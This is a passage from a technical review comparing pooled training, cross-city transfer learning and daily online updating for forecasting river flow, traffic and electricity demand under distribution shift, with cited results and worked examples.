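The same-day rule is harsh for daily data, since a good forecast can fall on the wrong day when a river peaks around midnight. An unmeasured river also has no observed threshold to use. But the results were poor under the original rules too, with 66 percent of ten-year floods and 86 percent of hundred-year floods undetected. The critique does not weaken the case for pooling over the available global alternative, GloFAS. It does show that an advantage over GloFAS is little evidence that people should evacuate based on a forecast, especially where a locally calibrated model exists.

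### How much a local gauge still adds

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of the value of local data, because it compares the same network, the second version of Google's system, trained with and without the target basins' flow records. Across about 1,220 basins, the median NSE for the current day was 0.83 with those records. Leaving them out reduced the NSE by a median of 0.12. The network that included local records was also trained on many other basins, so it is a stricter standard than a model trained on one river.

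The new version has a different network design, trains on more rivers, and adds weather forecasts from GraphCast, an AI system from Google DeepMind. The first two changes alone improved forecasts for gauged rivers but not for ungauged ones. Seven days ahead, the median NSE for ungauged rivers was 0.37 in both the old version and the new one without GraphCast. Adding GraphCast raised it to 0.48.

This result casts some doubt on the claim that more rivers always help. The rising curve in the 2024 paper came from tests on rivers that were also in the training set, and it may flatten sooner for rivers that are not. However, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of adding rivers. The first version predicted its test rivers in ten rotating groups, while the second had a single set of withheld rivers, which may have left it with fewer neighbouring rivers to learn from. The design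 also changed when the rivers were added, so one change could have helped while the other did harm.

The quality of the weather data seems to matter at least as much as the number of rivers. In *Predicting streamflow with LSTM networks using global datasets* (2023), training with ERA5, a global weather reconstruction, gave a median NSE of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the alternative weather data. But ERA5 did better in the western and north-western United States, with 0.83 against 0.78. Replacing local catchment descriptors with global ones made no significant difference.

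### Scattered gaps and empty regions

When researchers withhold basins at random, most of the withheld basins have neighbours in the training set, and some may have a training gauge upstream on the same river. The test therefore measures how well the network interpolates between known points. Whole countries have few public records, so the test probably overstates accuracy in an unmeasured region.

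Nearing and colleagues also ran harder tests, in which they withheld all the gauges in a separate river system, a continent or one of 13 climate zones. When they withheld whole climate zones, the network lost much of the advantage it had in the scattered test, and GloFAS performed about as well on some measures. GloFAS may have had calibrated gauges in those zones while the network had none, so matching it is still a respectable result. A likely reason for the lost advantage is that removing a climate zone removes a whole range of descriptor values, such as those of the driest basins, so the network has to extrapolate. If a continent is missing, other continents may still supply similar climates.

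### Building in physical equations

Hybrid models are meant to make such extrapolation safer. In a common design, a neural network converts a catchment's descriptors into the parameters of a conventional model, such as the size of its soil store and how fast it drains. The conventional model then calculates daily flow. Because its equations are differentiable, a computer can trace errors in the flow back through them and adjust the network. The model cannot create or lose water, even in an unusual catchment.

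Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The Suitability Of Differentiable, Physics-Informed Machine Learning Hydrologic Models For Ungauged Regions*, tested such hybrids in scattered ungauged basins and in whole regions without gauges. The hybrids were more accurate than an LSTM in the whole-region test. The researchers attribute this to the hybrids' parameters, whose geographical patterns stayed stable even when training data were very scarce. Hybrids can't represent processes that their equations omit, so they tend to struggle in polar and very dry regions and in basins where people control much of the water.

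Where training data are plentiful, adding physics to a learned model seems to help little. In their 2019 test on ungauged basins, Kratzert and colleagues saw signs that physical constraints might help. Five years later, Kratzert and colleagues wrote that every attempt they knew of to add physics to a properly trained LSTM had made it less accurate. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, reviews hybrids that come within 0.02 of the LSTM's median NSE on US basins. One of them averages 16 parallel copies of a conventional model, and most of its gain comes from the averaging. Xia also cites an experiment in which networks fitted deliberately damaged equations almost as well as sound ones. It is therefore unclear whether hybrids extrapolate better because their equations are right or only because they are less flexible.

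Xia's own model contains no daily neural network. It has one set of equations for all catchments and 35 parameters for each, and AI agents helped to refine it. Xia compared single models with two kinds of LSTM on the same inputs, in years that none of them had trained on:

| Median NSE, gauged catchments | Xia's model | Stateful LSTM | Entity-aware LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (602) | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
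| United States (593) | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| Australia (505) | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

When Xia averaged several models of each kind, the LSTMs kept a small lead of 0.003 to 0.012. Xia developed the equations without the Australian catchments, so the equations' success there suggests that rivers on different continents follow rules of the same form. This weakens the case for LSTMs in particular but strengthens the case for pooling, which depends on such common rules. However, these catchments all had gauges, so the figures don't show how well the model would do in catchments without them.

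### A warmer climate

Supporters of pooling also argue that it could help a network handle climate change. If a basin becomes drier, it may come to resemble basins that are already dry, which a pooled network has learned from but a network trained on that basin alone has not. Kratzert and colleagues describe this as a basin moving within the range of conditions that the training data cover.

The analogy is imperfect. A basin that warms by several degrees keeps its old slopes and, for a long time, its old soils, so its new combination of weather and terrain may match no existing basin. Several of the descriptors, such as aridity and snow cover, are long-term climate averages. Cohen and colleagues treat them as constant, but they gradually become wrong as a basin warms.

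The main tests are fair tests of unfamiliar years, but they don't require the network to forecast a climate outside its training data, so they offer little evidence of how well it would do so. The 2024 comparison used 1999 to 2008 for training and the previous decade, which was not warmer, for testing. Google's tests predict each year between 2016 and 2023 with a network usually trained on both earlier and later years. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, which found that LSTMs depart from principles of catchment hydrology in ways that can make forecasts less robust to extremes and climatic shifts.

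Hybrids may have an advantage here, but the evidence is indirect. Feng and colleagues found that their models, which were not trained on evapotranspiration (the water that returns to the air from soil and plants), still produced realistic seasonal patterns of it, even far from the training gauges. A model that simulates evapotranspiration well is more likely to respond realistically to heat, since warming changes river flow partly by changing evapotranspiration.

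### Why people are harder to pool than rivers

Pooling works for rivers under three conditions. The training places have to be varied enough that a new place falls within their range. In the climate-zone test, the advantage of pooling shrank when it didn't. The descriptors have to distinguish places that respond differently to the same inputs. The places also have to share a mechanism, so that a rule learned in one holds in another. Large-scale pretraining relaxes this last condition by mixing time series from unrelated fields.

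Rivers nearly meet all three. Snow melts and water runs downhill in every country, and maps and satellites provide slope, soil and vegetation even where nobody has measured them on the ground. The exceptions tend to involve people. Cohen and colleagues found that their new version improved less in ungauged basins with more lakes and reservoirs. Their descriptors include a reservoir's volume but not its operator's rules for releasing water, which can be quite different for reservoirs of the same size.

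Electricity demand and road traffic depend on human decisions far more than rivers do. Two districts with the same population density and income may differ in working hours, school holidays and heating systems, and no global map records all of these. Researchers have still trained traffic forecasters on combined data from multiple cities, but these models often rely on location embeddings to represent local habits, and a model has no learned embedding for a place it wasn't trained on.

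The mechanism can also change everywhere at once, as it did for electricity demand during the lockdowns. Training on pre-2020 data from a hundred more countries would not have prepared a model for that, because none of those countries had locked down. Pooling data across places helps with an abrupt break only if some of those places have already been through something similar.

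## The case for adapting the model to its target

Unlike a river without a gauge, a city that installs traffic sensors starts collecting outcomes at once and has a small sample of local behaviour within days. Advocates of adaptation want the model to learn from that sample because they doubt that any set of descriptors can account for the differences between cities. *Cross City Traffic Flow Generation via Retrieval Augmented Diffusion Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this doubt. In its data, districts with similar roads, populations and businesses tended to have similar traffic if they were in the same city, but this pattern was much less reliable across cities.

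Most research on this problem concerns "cross-city transfer", in which the source cities have weeks to years of data and the target has between one and ten days. The methods fall into four families, and most of them end with ordinary fine-tuning on the target. Their value therefore depends on how much they improve accuracy over fine-tuning alone.

### Making cities look alike to the model

Before it produces a forecast, a neural network converts its input into an intermediate list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. If the target's representations lie outside the source's range, the final layers have to work with values they never received in training. One family of methods discourages this with a penalty:

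minimise L_source + λ · D(S, T)

L_source is the forecast error on the source, S and T are the representations from the two places, D is a distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Two distances are common:

- Maximum mean discrepancy: D = ‖mean of φ(s) − mean of φ(t)‖², where φ is a fixed transformation that expands each representation, so that the averages also reflect its spread and shape.
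- Covariance alignment: D = ‖C_S − C_T‖², up to a constant, where each matrix C records how strongly every pair of numbers in the representation varies together.

*Semantic-Fused Multi-Granularity Cross-City Traffic Prediction* (2023) describes ST-DAAN, a 2021 system for cities that uses the first distance. *Transferable Graph Structure Learning for Graph-based Traffic Forecasting Across Cities* (Jin, Chen and Yang, 2023) uses the second in its system, TransGTR. Large swings in traffic between rush hour and the weekend can hide the differences between cities, so TransGTR removes these swings from the representations before comparing them.

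Adversarial methods, the second family, replace the fixed distance with a classifier that tries to identify the city behind each representation. An encoder e produces the representations, a forecaster f uses them, and a classifier c examines them:

min over e and f, max over c: L_source(e, f) − λ · L_city(e, c)

L_city is the classifier's error. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this error and the encoder to increase it, while the encoder must still support good forecasts. When the classifier performs no better than chance, it can no longer identify the city from the representations.

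Both families need the target's inputs but not its outcomes. This helps little in traffic forecasting, because the inputs are recent traffic readings, so a city with a day of inputs also has a day of outcomes. The greater limitation is that both address covariate shift but not concept shift, so neither would detect that the same representation is followed by different traffic in two cities.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

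Meta-learning looks for starting weights that a few steps of fine-tuning can adapt to a new city. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the usual method, known as MAML. Let θ be the starting weights, L_c the error on one sample of data from source city c, and L′_c the error on a second sample from the same city. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which an error rises fastest, and α and η are step sizes. Training alternates between two updates:

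1. Inner update, for each source city: θ_c = θ − α ∇L_c(θ)
2. Outer update: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ Σ_c L′_c(θ_c)

The inner update fine-tunes the model as a trial, and the outer update adjusts the starting weights so that these trials end with lower errors. For the target city, the modeller repeats the inner update on local data, which must include outcomes.

Pooled training minimises the error before any adaptation, so its starting point can be very different from that of MAML, which minimises the error after adaptation. Suppose a model has one weight, whose best value is 0 in city A and 10 in city B. The error grows with the square of the distance from the best value, nine times as steeply in A as in B, and one update covers 90 percent of the distance in A and 10 percent in B. Pooled training settles at 1. One update then brings the weight within 0.1 of A's best value but leaves it 8.1 from B's.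 MAML starts at 9, and one update leaves the weight 0.9 from the best value in either city. With more data and more updates, the starting point matters less.

### Matching similar districts

The fourth family assumes that two cities can differ overall and still contain similar districts. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-City Transfer Learning for Deep Spatio-Temporal Prediction*, divided each city into squares of one kilometre. Their system, RegionTrans, pairs every target square r with the source square r* whose traffic correlates with it most strongly. It then fine-tunes a source model with two goals:

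minimise (1 − w) · L_target + w · Σ_r ρ(r, r*) · ‖x_r − x_r*‖²

L_target is the forecast error on the target, x_r is the representation of square r, ρ is the correlation, and w balances the two goals. The pairing needs one to three days of target outcomes from dates that the source also covers, or a longer record of something related, such as social-media check-ins. Other systems weight the source districts instead. CrossTReS (2022), for example, gives less weight to those that seem unhelpful to the target. SCOT (2026) points out that many of these methods assume comparable units such as grid squares. Real districts differ in number and shape, so they have no natural one-to-one pairing.

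In tests on bike-share trips in three US cities, RegionTrans had up to 10.7 percent lower error than the best alternative. Part of this improvement came from its different network design, since removing the matching term raised its error by at most 5 percent.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Cities*, made a fairer comparison, with the same underlying network for every transfer method. Their system, MetaST, adds a shared memory of typical daily patterns to MAML. The sources were taxi records from New York, Washington and Porto in Portugal, and the targets were Chicago and Boston. The table gives the root mean squared error for hourly pick-ups, by the amount of target data:

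| Method | Chicago, 1 day | Chicago, 7 days | Boston, 1 day | Boston, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 2.83 | 2.18 | 11.07 | 7.71 |
| Network, target data only | 11.14 | 4.12 | 30.01 | 13.28 |
| Washington, then fine-tuning | 4.13 | 2.17 | 14.39 | 9.19 |
| Porto, then fine-tuning | 2.72 | 1.70 | 14.12 | 7.63 |
| Three cities pooled, then fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.69 | 9.90 | 6.68 |
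| MAML | 2.13 | 1.61 | 8.13 | 5.88 |
| MetaST | 2.06 | 1.57 | 7.48 | 5.67 |

With one day of Chicago data, pooled training with fine-tuning achieved 97 percent of MetaST's improvement over the network with no source data, but that network is a weak baseline because even a historical average was far more accurate. MetaST's error was lower than that of pooled training with fine-tuning by 11 percent in Chicago and 24 percent in Boston with one day of data, and by 7 and 15 percent with seven days. This is good evidence for meta-learning, particularly when data are very scarce, although it comes from only two target cities.

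### Adversarial training on highway networks

Tang, Lam and colleagues (2022) applied the adversarial approach to road sensors in *Domain Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Network*. Their system, DASTNet, uses an hour of traffic flow data to forecast the flow 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. The data came from three networks of California highway sensors, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. The researchers treated each network in turn as the target, pretrained the model on the other two, and fine-tuned it on ten consecutive days of data from the target. During pretraining, they also gave the encoder the target's road map, but not its traffic data, and trained the classifier to tell the three networks apart.

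The baselines were a historical average, support vector regression and seven neural networks. DASTNet's MAE was 6 to 13 percent lower than that of the best baseline. But the baselines had only the ten days of target data, so this margin combines the benefits of extra data, a different design and alignment. Tang and colleagues separated these by removing parts of their own system. The table shows the MAE at 15, 30 and 60 minutes:

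| Target | No pretraining | Pretraining without the adversarial part | Full DASTNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 | 19.81 / 21.55 / 24.59 | 19.65 / 21.57 / 23.84 | 19.25 / 20.67 / 22.82 |
| PEMS07 | 21.71 / 24.61 / 28.88 | 21.80 / 24.52 / 28.61 | 20.91 / 22.96 / 26.88 |
| PEMS08 | 16.50 / 17.95 / 19.69 | 16.51 / 17.58 / 19.37 | 15.26 / 16.41 / 18.84 |

Ordinary pretraining barely helped, and it made accuracy slightly worse in three of the nine comparisons. Adding the adversarial part lowered the error by 2 to 8 percent. This is the strongest result for alignment in the cross-city literature, because the network and the data are the same with and without the adversarial part.

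Part of the gain from adversarial training may come from correcting a problem that the system's own inputs created. The encoder receives each sensor's position on the road map as coordinates from a program called node2vec. Separate runs of node2vec produce coordinates that are not comparable, so without adversarial training the model starts with a mismatch unrelated to how people drive. On PEMS08, a variant with no map information had an MAE of 15.99 at 15 minutes, better than the 16.51 of the version with unaligned map information.

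Jin and colleagues later compared several methods on the same forecasting network, Graph WaveNet. They pretrained it on METR-LA, a dataset of Los Angeles highway speeds, and fine-tuned it on seven days of data from PEMSD7M, another California dataset. The two earlier methods, RegionTrans and DASTNet, had almost no advantage over plain fine-tuning. At 30 minutes, the root mean squared error was 5.645 for plain fine-tuning, 5.654 for RegionTrans and 5.659 for DASTNet. At 60 minutes, it was 7.038, 6.986 and 6.976, respectively.

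TransGTR itself did better, with errors of 5.461 and 6.565. It also learns which sensors are related, whereas the other methods rely on a predefined graph, and this contributed more than alignment did. At 60 minutes, learning these links lowered the error from 7.038 to 6.764, and the covariance penalty lowered it a further 3 percent, to 6.565.

### When a source makes the forecast worse

Negative transfer occurs when adding source data makes a model less accurate on the target. In the RegionTrans tests, for example, a network called DeepST had an error of 0.350 when trained on a single day of New York bike trips. Pretraining it on two years of Washington trips and then fine-tuning it on the same day of New York trips raised the error to 0.363. RegionTrans had an error of 0.328 with the same source data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two cities differ as a whole but have similar districts,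 such as business centres.

Matching helped less when Yao and colleagues tested it on the same network as competing methods. With Washington as the source and one day of Boston taxi data, it reduced the error from 14.39 to 13.98, still far above the 11.07 from predicting the historical average.

It is also hard to predict which source city will do harm. Washington was the worst of the three taxi sources for both targets, and Porto, on another continent, was the best for Chicago. But for bike trips in Chicago, Washington was a much better source than New York. Pooling sources reduces the risk because it dilutes a bad one. The pooled taxi model usually had a lower error than a model trained on any single city, though a model trained on Porto alone was slightly better with three days of Chicago data.

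Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Drawing Informative Gradients from Sources*, published in 2025, try to filter out harmful information during training. Their method, TSJT, trains on the sources and the target together and computes a separate gradient for each, g_S and g_T. It then splits the source gradient in two:

g_parallel = (⟨g_S, g_T⟩ / ⟨g_T, g_T⟩) · g_T, and g_perpendicular = g_S − g_parallel

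TSJT always keeps the perpendicular part, which should leave the target error unchanged for a small step. It keeps the parallel part only if it points the same way as the target gradient. For example, if g_T is (1, 0) and g_S is (−2, 3), TSJT discards (−2, 0) and keeps (0, 3).

Zhang and colleagues tested TSJT on highway speeds from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and on road speeds from Chengdu and Shenzhen. Each place served once as the target, with three days of data, while the other three served as sources. In Los Angeles, TSJT had an average MAE of 3.38, compared with 3.58 for the best rival, 3.70 for TransGTR and 3.73 for DASTNet. In Shenzhen, its average MAE was 2.15, compared with 2.17 for the best rival. Averaged over the four places, TSJT improved on the best rival by about 4 percent.

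Whatever the selection method, a city with less data depends more on choosing good sources but has less evidence for choosing them. TSJT, for example, evaluates each update on four target examples, alongside 124 from the sources. Three days of traffic data may also include no weekend, so a source district that matches the target well on weekdays may be a poor match on Saturday.

### Generating a separate model for each location

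The most tailored recent method produces a new set of weights for every location. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Alignment to Parameter Generation*, forecast data traffic at mobile-phone base stations, so that operators can plan capacity and switch equipment off when demand is low. They argue that a few noisy days are too little to align one city's data with another's. Their system, CDPG, works in three steps:

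1. It trains a small forecaster, with about 6,000 parameters, for each base station in the source cities.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into structured output, learns to generate such parameters from a description of the station. The description combines a satellite image, an AI-written summary of the land use and a typical pattern of traffic.
3. For each target station, the diffusion model generates parameters from the station's description, and the system fine-tunes them on three days of local data.

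The data cover 4,505 stations in Shanghai in 2014, 8,000 in Nanjing in 2021 and 7,702 in Nanchang in 2023. Each city served once as the target, with the other two as sources. The nine baselines included MetaST and an earlier system that also generates parameters by diffusion. ADAPTIVE, which aligns base stations with the help of a database of urban features, was the strongest at the shortest horizon. The table gives the MAE 30 minutes ahead, on rescaled data:

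| Method | Shanghai | Nanjing | Nanchang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, fine-tuned | 0.2590 | 0.2725 | 0.2500 |
| Weights generated without a description, fine-tuned | 0.1963 | 0.2142 | 0.1895 |
| ADAPTIVE | 0.1949 | 0.2051 | 0.1882 |
| CDPG without fine-tuning | 0.1947 | 0.2124 | 0.1878 |
| CDPG | 0.1786 | 0.1929 | 0.1699 |

CDPG's error was 6 to 10 percent lower than ADAPTIVE's. In the second row, the stations begin fine-tuning with weights typical of the source cities, not tailored to the location. These weights achieved about three quarters of CDPG's improvement over random weights. The descriptions then reduced the error by another 9 to 10 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the cities have in common, as supporters of pooling would expect, but tailoring made a worthwhile further difference.

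Using more source cities also reduced the error. For Nanchang, the error was 0.1803 with Shanghai alone as the source, 0.1781 with Nanjing alone and 0.1699 with both.

### Target data, baselines and reused datasets

These methods usually need some target data, though not much. Most of the forecasters need one to ten days of outcomes. CDPG can skip fine-tuning but still needs a short sample to choose a traffic pattern. The stated amount can also be too low. Tang and colleagues cut DASTNet's training data to ten days but chose some of the model's settings using the original validation set, which contains more target data. A city with only ten days of records would not have that extra data. Methods that use only maps and population figures, such as the one by Li, Wang and colleagues, generate typical traffic patterns and do not forecast particular days.

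The choice of baselines is a more serious weakness. A tailored method should have to beat a pooled model that has had the same fine-tuning, since fine-tuning alone can greatly reduce error. In *City-Conditioned Memory for Multi-City Traffic and Mobility Forecasting* (2025), a short round of fine-tuning reduced a standard network's MSE from 566.0 to 214.7 after a move from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. MetaST beat such a baseline, and DASTNet's version without the adversarial part is close to one. The studies of RegionTrans and TransGTR used baselines trained on a single city and then fine-tuned. The studies of TSJT and CDPG used meta-learning and other specialised methods, but not a plain pooled and fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues also omit simple baselines such as the historical average, which beat several transferred models in Yao and colleagues' tests. The 2021 traffic competition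 offers a more direct comparison of tailored and pooled models.

The datasets also cover a narrower range of places than "cross-city" suggests. METR-LA, PEMS-BAY, PEMSD7M and the three networks in the DASTNet study all come from highway sensors in California. PEMSD7M is named after District 7 of the state's transport agency, which covers Los Angeles and Ventura counties, so a transfer from METR-LA to PEMSD7M stays mostly within the Los Angeles area. When many papers report results on the same few datasets, researchers may also favour designs that happen to suit those datasets.

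Results from other settings, including CDPG's on phone data, make it less likely that tailoring helps only on highways. TransGTR also beat plain fine-tuning on Hong Kong road speeds. *Bridge* (2026) forecasts delivery demand by retrieving similar past situations and what followed them. Over 12 pairings of source and target city, retrieval reduced the average MAE from 3.904 to 3.730, about 4 percent, and it helped in every pairing. However, the typical gain over a strong alternative is only a few percent, and some of the tests are very short. Nanchang's records cover one week, and CDPG is tested on the last 15 percent of them, or about a day.

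Nearly all of these experiments measure spatial shift under ordinary conditions. CDPG's three days of target data come immediately before its test period, so the experiment doesn't show how the model performs when local habits change after adaptation. Other researchers look for relations that stay stable across years. A modeller could in principle treat a lockdown as a new city and adapt the model to data from its first few days, but these studies did not test this.

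## The case for updating the model every day

Unlike a traffic model that adapts to three days of local data and then stops learning, an electricity forecasting model can keep learning because new outcomes arrive every day. Statisticians at Électricité de France (EDF) therefore argue that nobody has to foresee a break in behaviour if the model corrects itself quickly afterwards. They tried this approach on the French lockdown, and two of them later used it to win an international forecasting competition.

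### Frozen effects and moving multipliers

Obst and colleagues start from EDF's additive model, in which demand is a sum of separate effects:

y_t = β₀ + f₁(x_{t,1}) + … + f_d(x_{t,d}) + ε_t

Here y_t is demand on day t, each x is an input such as the temperature or the previous day's demand, each f is a curve that the model learned before the pandemic, and ε_t is noise. Every half-hour of the day has its own model, so each of the 48 models receives only one new outcome a day.

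One outcome a day is too little data to re-estimate a set of curves, so the researchers kept the curves fixed and adjusted only their weights. Each effect gets a multiplier θ, and the forecast becomes a weighted sum, θ₀ + θ₁f₁ + … + θ_d f_d. With nine effects and a constant, there are ten numbers to adjust. If yesterday's demand becomes a poorer guide to today's, its multiplier can fall while the temperature curve keeps its shape.

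A Kalman filter tracks the multipliers. This is a standard method, dating from 1960, for estimating a changing quantity that nobody can measure directly. It assumes that the multipliers take a random step each day, θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t. The covariance matrix of these steps, Q, sets their typical size. The filter stores a current estimate θ̂_t and a matrix P_t, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. Let f_t be the vector of frozen effects on day t and σ² the variance of the noise. Each day then has four steps:

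1. Predict demand: ŷ_t = θ̂_tᵀ f_t
2. Compute the gain: k_t = P_t f_t / (f_tᵀ P_t f_t + σ²)
3. Correct the multipliers: θ̂_{t+1} = θ̂_t + k_t (y_t − ŷ_t)
4. Update the uncertainty: P_{t+1} = P_t − k_t f_tᵀ P_t + Q

The gain sets how much of a forecasting error goes into the multipliers. It is high when P is large relative to the noise. Each outcome reduces P, and Q then adds some uncertainty back. If Q is zero, P shrinks year after year until another day's outcome hardly changes the multipliers. A large Q keeps the filter adapting quickly, but the multipliers then also move after a strike or a faulty reading.

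Obst and colleagues chose the everyday value of Q from the training years, which were calm. At the start of lockdown they raised it for one day, to the level of uncertainty at the start of the training data. This made the uncertainty in the filter's multipliers about as large as it would be with no data, but kept the old estimates as a starting point. One day is enough because P falls again by itself as outcomes come in.

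### One update in numbers

Suppose a model has a single effect, which equals 50 gigawatts for a certain half-hour, and a multiplier of 1. The noise variance is 1. The forecast is 50 gigawatts, but demand turns out to be 45.

In calm times P might be 0.0001. Then f²P = 2,500 × 0.0001 = 0.25, and the gain is 0.005 / 1.25 = 0.004. The error of −5 lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.98, so the next forecast under the same conditions is 49 gigawatts, which corrects a fifth of the error.

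Now suppose a forecaster raised Q the night before, so that P is 0.01. The gain becomes 0.5 / 26, or about 0.019. The multiplier falls to 0.904 and the next forecast is 45.2 gigawatts, which corrects 96 percent of the error. This one outcome also reduces P to about 0.0004, so the filter would correct only about half of the next error.

The quick filter is better if the drop lasts. If a one-day strike caused the drop and demand returns to 50 gigawatts, the quick filter's next forecast is 4.8 gigawatts too low, while the calm filter's is 1 gigawatt too low.

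### Fine-tuning the whole model

Multipliers can scale a curve but can't change its shape. As an alternative, Obst and colleagues fine-tuned all the coefficients that make up the curves. Each day they started again from the pre-pandemic coefficients and took a fixed number of gradient steps, between 50 and 100, to reduce the squared errors on the lockdown days so far. The number of steps plays a similar role to Q. More steps let the coefficients move further from their old values, but too many would fit them to the noise in a handful of lockdown days.

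The extra freedom made little difference. In the evening half-hour the researchers examined, only the coefficients on past demand changed noticeably, and a multiplier can adjust most of those too.

### French errors by method

The table gives the MAPE for French national demand, in percent. A dash marks methods that apply only once a break has occurred.

| Method | 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
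|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, never updated | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Same, with an ARIMA model of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Multipliers refitted with more weight on recent days | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 but raised once | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Kalman filter, everyday Q | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, everyday Q, raised once | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
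| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasters | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Most of the benefit of updating the model every day came from discounting old data. Whether the researchers did this with a filter or with gradient steps mattered much less. With Q at zero, the filter used every new outcome, but a month of lockdown had little weight compared with almost eight years of ordinary days. Its error in the first month was 4.81 percent, practically the same as that of the model that never changed. The everyday Q, which suited calm years, reduced the error to 3.66 percent, and raising Q once reduced it to 2.79 percent.

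In the calm months, the filter with the everyday Q was slightly more accurate than the fixed model, so a utility could run such a filter all the time without losing accuracy. The one-off increase, however, requires someone to decide that a break has happened. Obst and colleagues decided this in hindsight, dating the break to 16 March, the day before the official lockdown began, because behaviour had already changed. A forecaster at the time might have recognised the break a day or two late.

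The method in the last row combines the 12 forecasters, giving more weight to those with a good recent record. One of them took its adjustment from Italian data, and another was the model that treats every day as a Saturday. The Saturday model was inaccurate on its own, but adding it reduced the combination's error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because its low forecasts partly cancelled the high ones from most of the others. After mid-April, when the others had corrected their bias, including it raised the error from 1.44 to 1.49 percent.

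### A competition without hindsight

In the 2021 IEEE DataPort competition, entrants forecast electricity demand in an undisclosed place where it averaged 1.1 gigawatts, about what a million people use in a rich country. Each day, they received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast every hour of the following day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The organisers scored the forecasts by MAE from 18 January to 16 February 2021 and allowed no outside data.

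Two of the EDF researchers, de Vilmarest and Goude, won the competition and described their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021). They extended the multiplier idea to other kinds of model, including a small neural network with hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons. They froze all of the network except its last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the ten values that reach it, so the Kalman equations apply to its weights unchanged.

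Their method, VIKING, is designed to avoid choosing Q by hand. It treats the size of the daily steps and the noise variance as unknown quantities that drift over time, and estimates them together with the weights. After a run of large errors in the same direction, the estimated step size can rise without anyone specifying that a break has occurred. The exact calculation is intractable, so VIKING approximates it with normal distributions.

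The table shows the MAE in megawatts over the competition month. All the models, including those in the first row, also have a correction based on their errors in the last 24 available hours.

| Updating | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Q = 0 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Q = 0, raised once in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
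| Everyday Q | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Everyday Q, raised once in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Large Q throughout | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Q learned online (VIKING) | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

Raising Q once and then setting it back to zero worked very well in France but more than doubled the neural network's error in the competition. France's test ended less than three months after the break. In the competition, with Q back at zero, the filter gave equal weight to all data since March 2020, a period of lockdowns and reopenings that probably didn't much resemble the following January. A single reset suits a change from one stable pattern to another, but a permanently large Q worked better for a year of repeated changes.

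VIKING did slightly worse than the large fixed Q, but came within 0.3 megawatts of it without anyone having to choose Q in this way. De Vilmarest and Goude set the fixed Q using data from 2020, so it already reflected how fast habits were changing. Updating barely helped the autoregression, which uses only past demand and so follows recent levels anyway.

A weighted combination of all 28 versions had an MAE of 10.9 megawatts, about 1 percent of average demand. The competition month was probably not hard to forecast, because an autoregression without updating had an error of only 14.6 megawatts that month, compared with 27.0 in January and February 2020, before the pandemic reached the data. The results show how well a model can recover from a break over ten months, but not how accurate it would have been when the break happened.

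### Weighting forecasters with different memories

Combining forecasters in this way is called online aggregation. In its simplest form, forecaster k receives a weight proportional to exp(−ηL_k), where L_k is its total error so far and η controls how fast the weights respond. If two forecasters have total errors of 50 and 70 megawatts and η is 0.1, the better one gets 88 percent of the weight. If it starts to do badly after a break, its total error grows faster than the other's and weight moves to the other forecaster.

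Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, relied mainly on this mechanism and finished third. He combined forecasts from four types of statistical model, each trained on eight different lengths of recent history, from 28 days to just over three years. The 28-day window excludes pre-pandemic data but is too short for a model to learn seasonal patterns. The aggregation method sets a separate learning rate for each trained model, then smooths the weights across the hours of the day so that a lucky streak at one hour has less influence.

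The procedure selected five models for the forecast of 1 February 2021. Two had learned from about three years of data, and others from as little as three months. On the validation days, their combination had an MAE about 10 percent lower than the best single model. Combining helped de Vilmarest and Goude less, reducing their error from 11.2 megawatts for their best single model to 10.9, perhaps because their models were already adaptive. Ziel had to infer public holidays from dips in past demand, since he did not know which country the data came from.

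The organisers' test found no significant difference among the top three entries. The competition is therefore good evidence that continuous correction helps in general, but not that the Kalman filter is better than aggregation. Complex models contributed little to either entry. Ziel tried neural networks and boosted decision trees but left them out because they were inaccurate. The best single model in the winning team's table is an updated linear regression.

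### Buildings that change and networks that forget

A larger neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update that improves the forecast for today's conditions can damage what the network learned about others. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Plain online learning, which takes one gradient step after each new observation, does nothing to prevent it. Continual learning methods try to preserve old knowledge while adding new knowledge.

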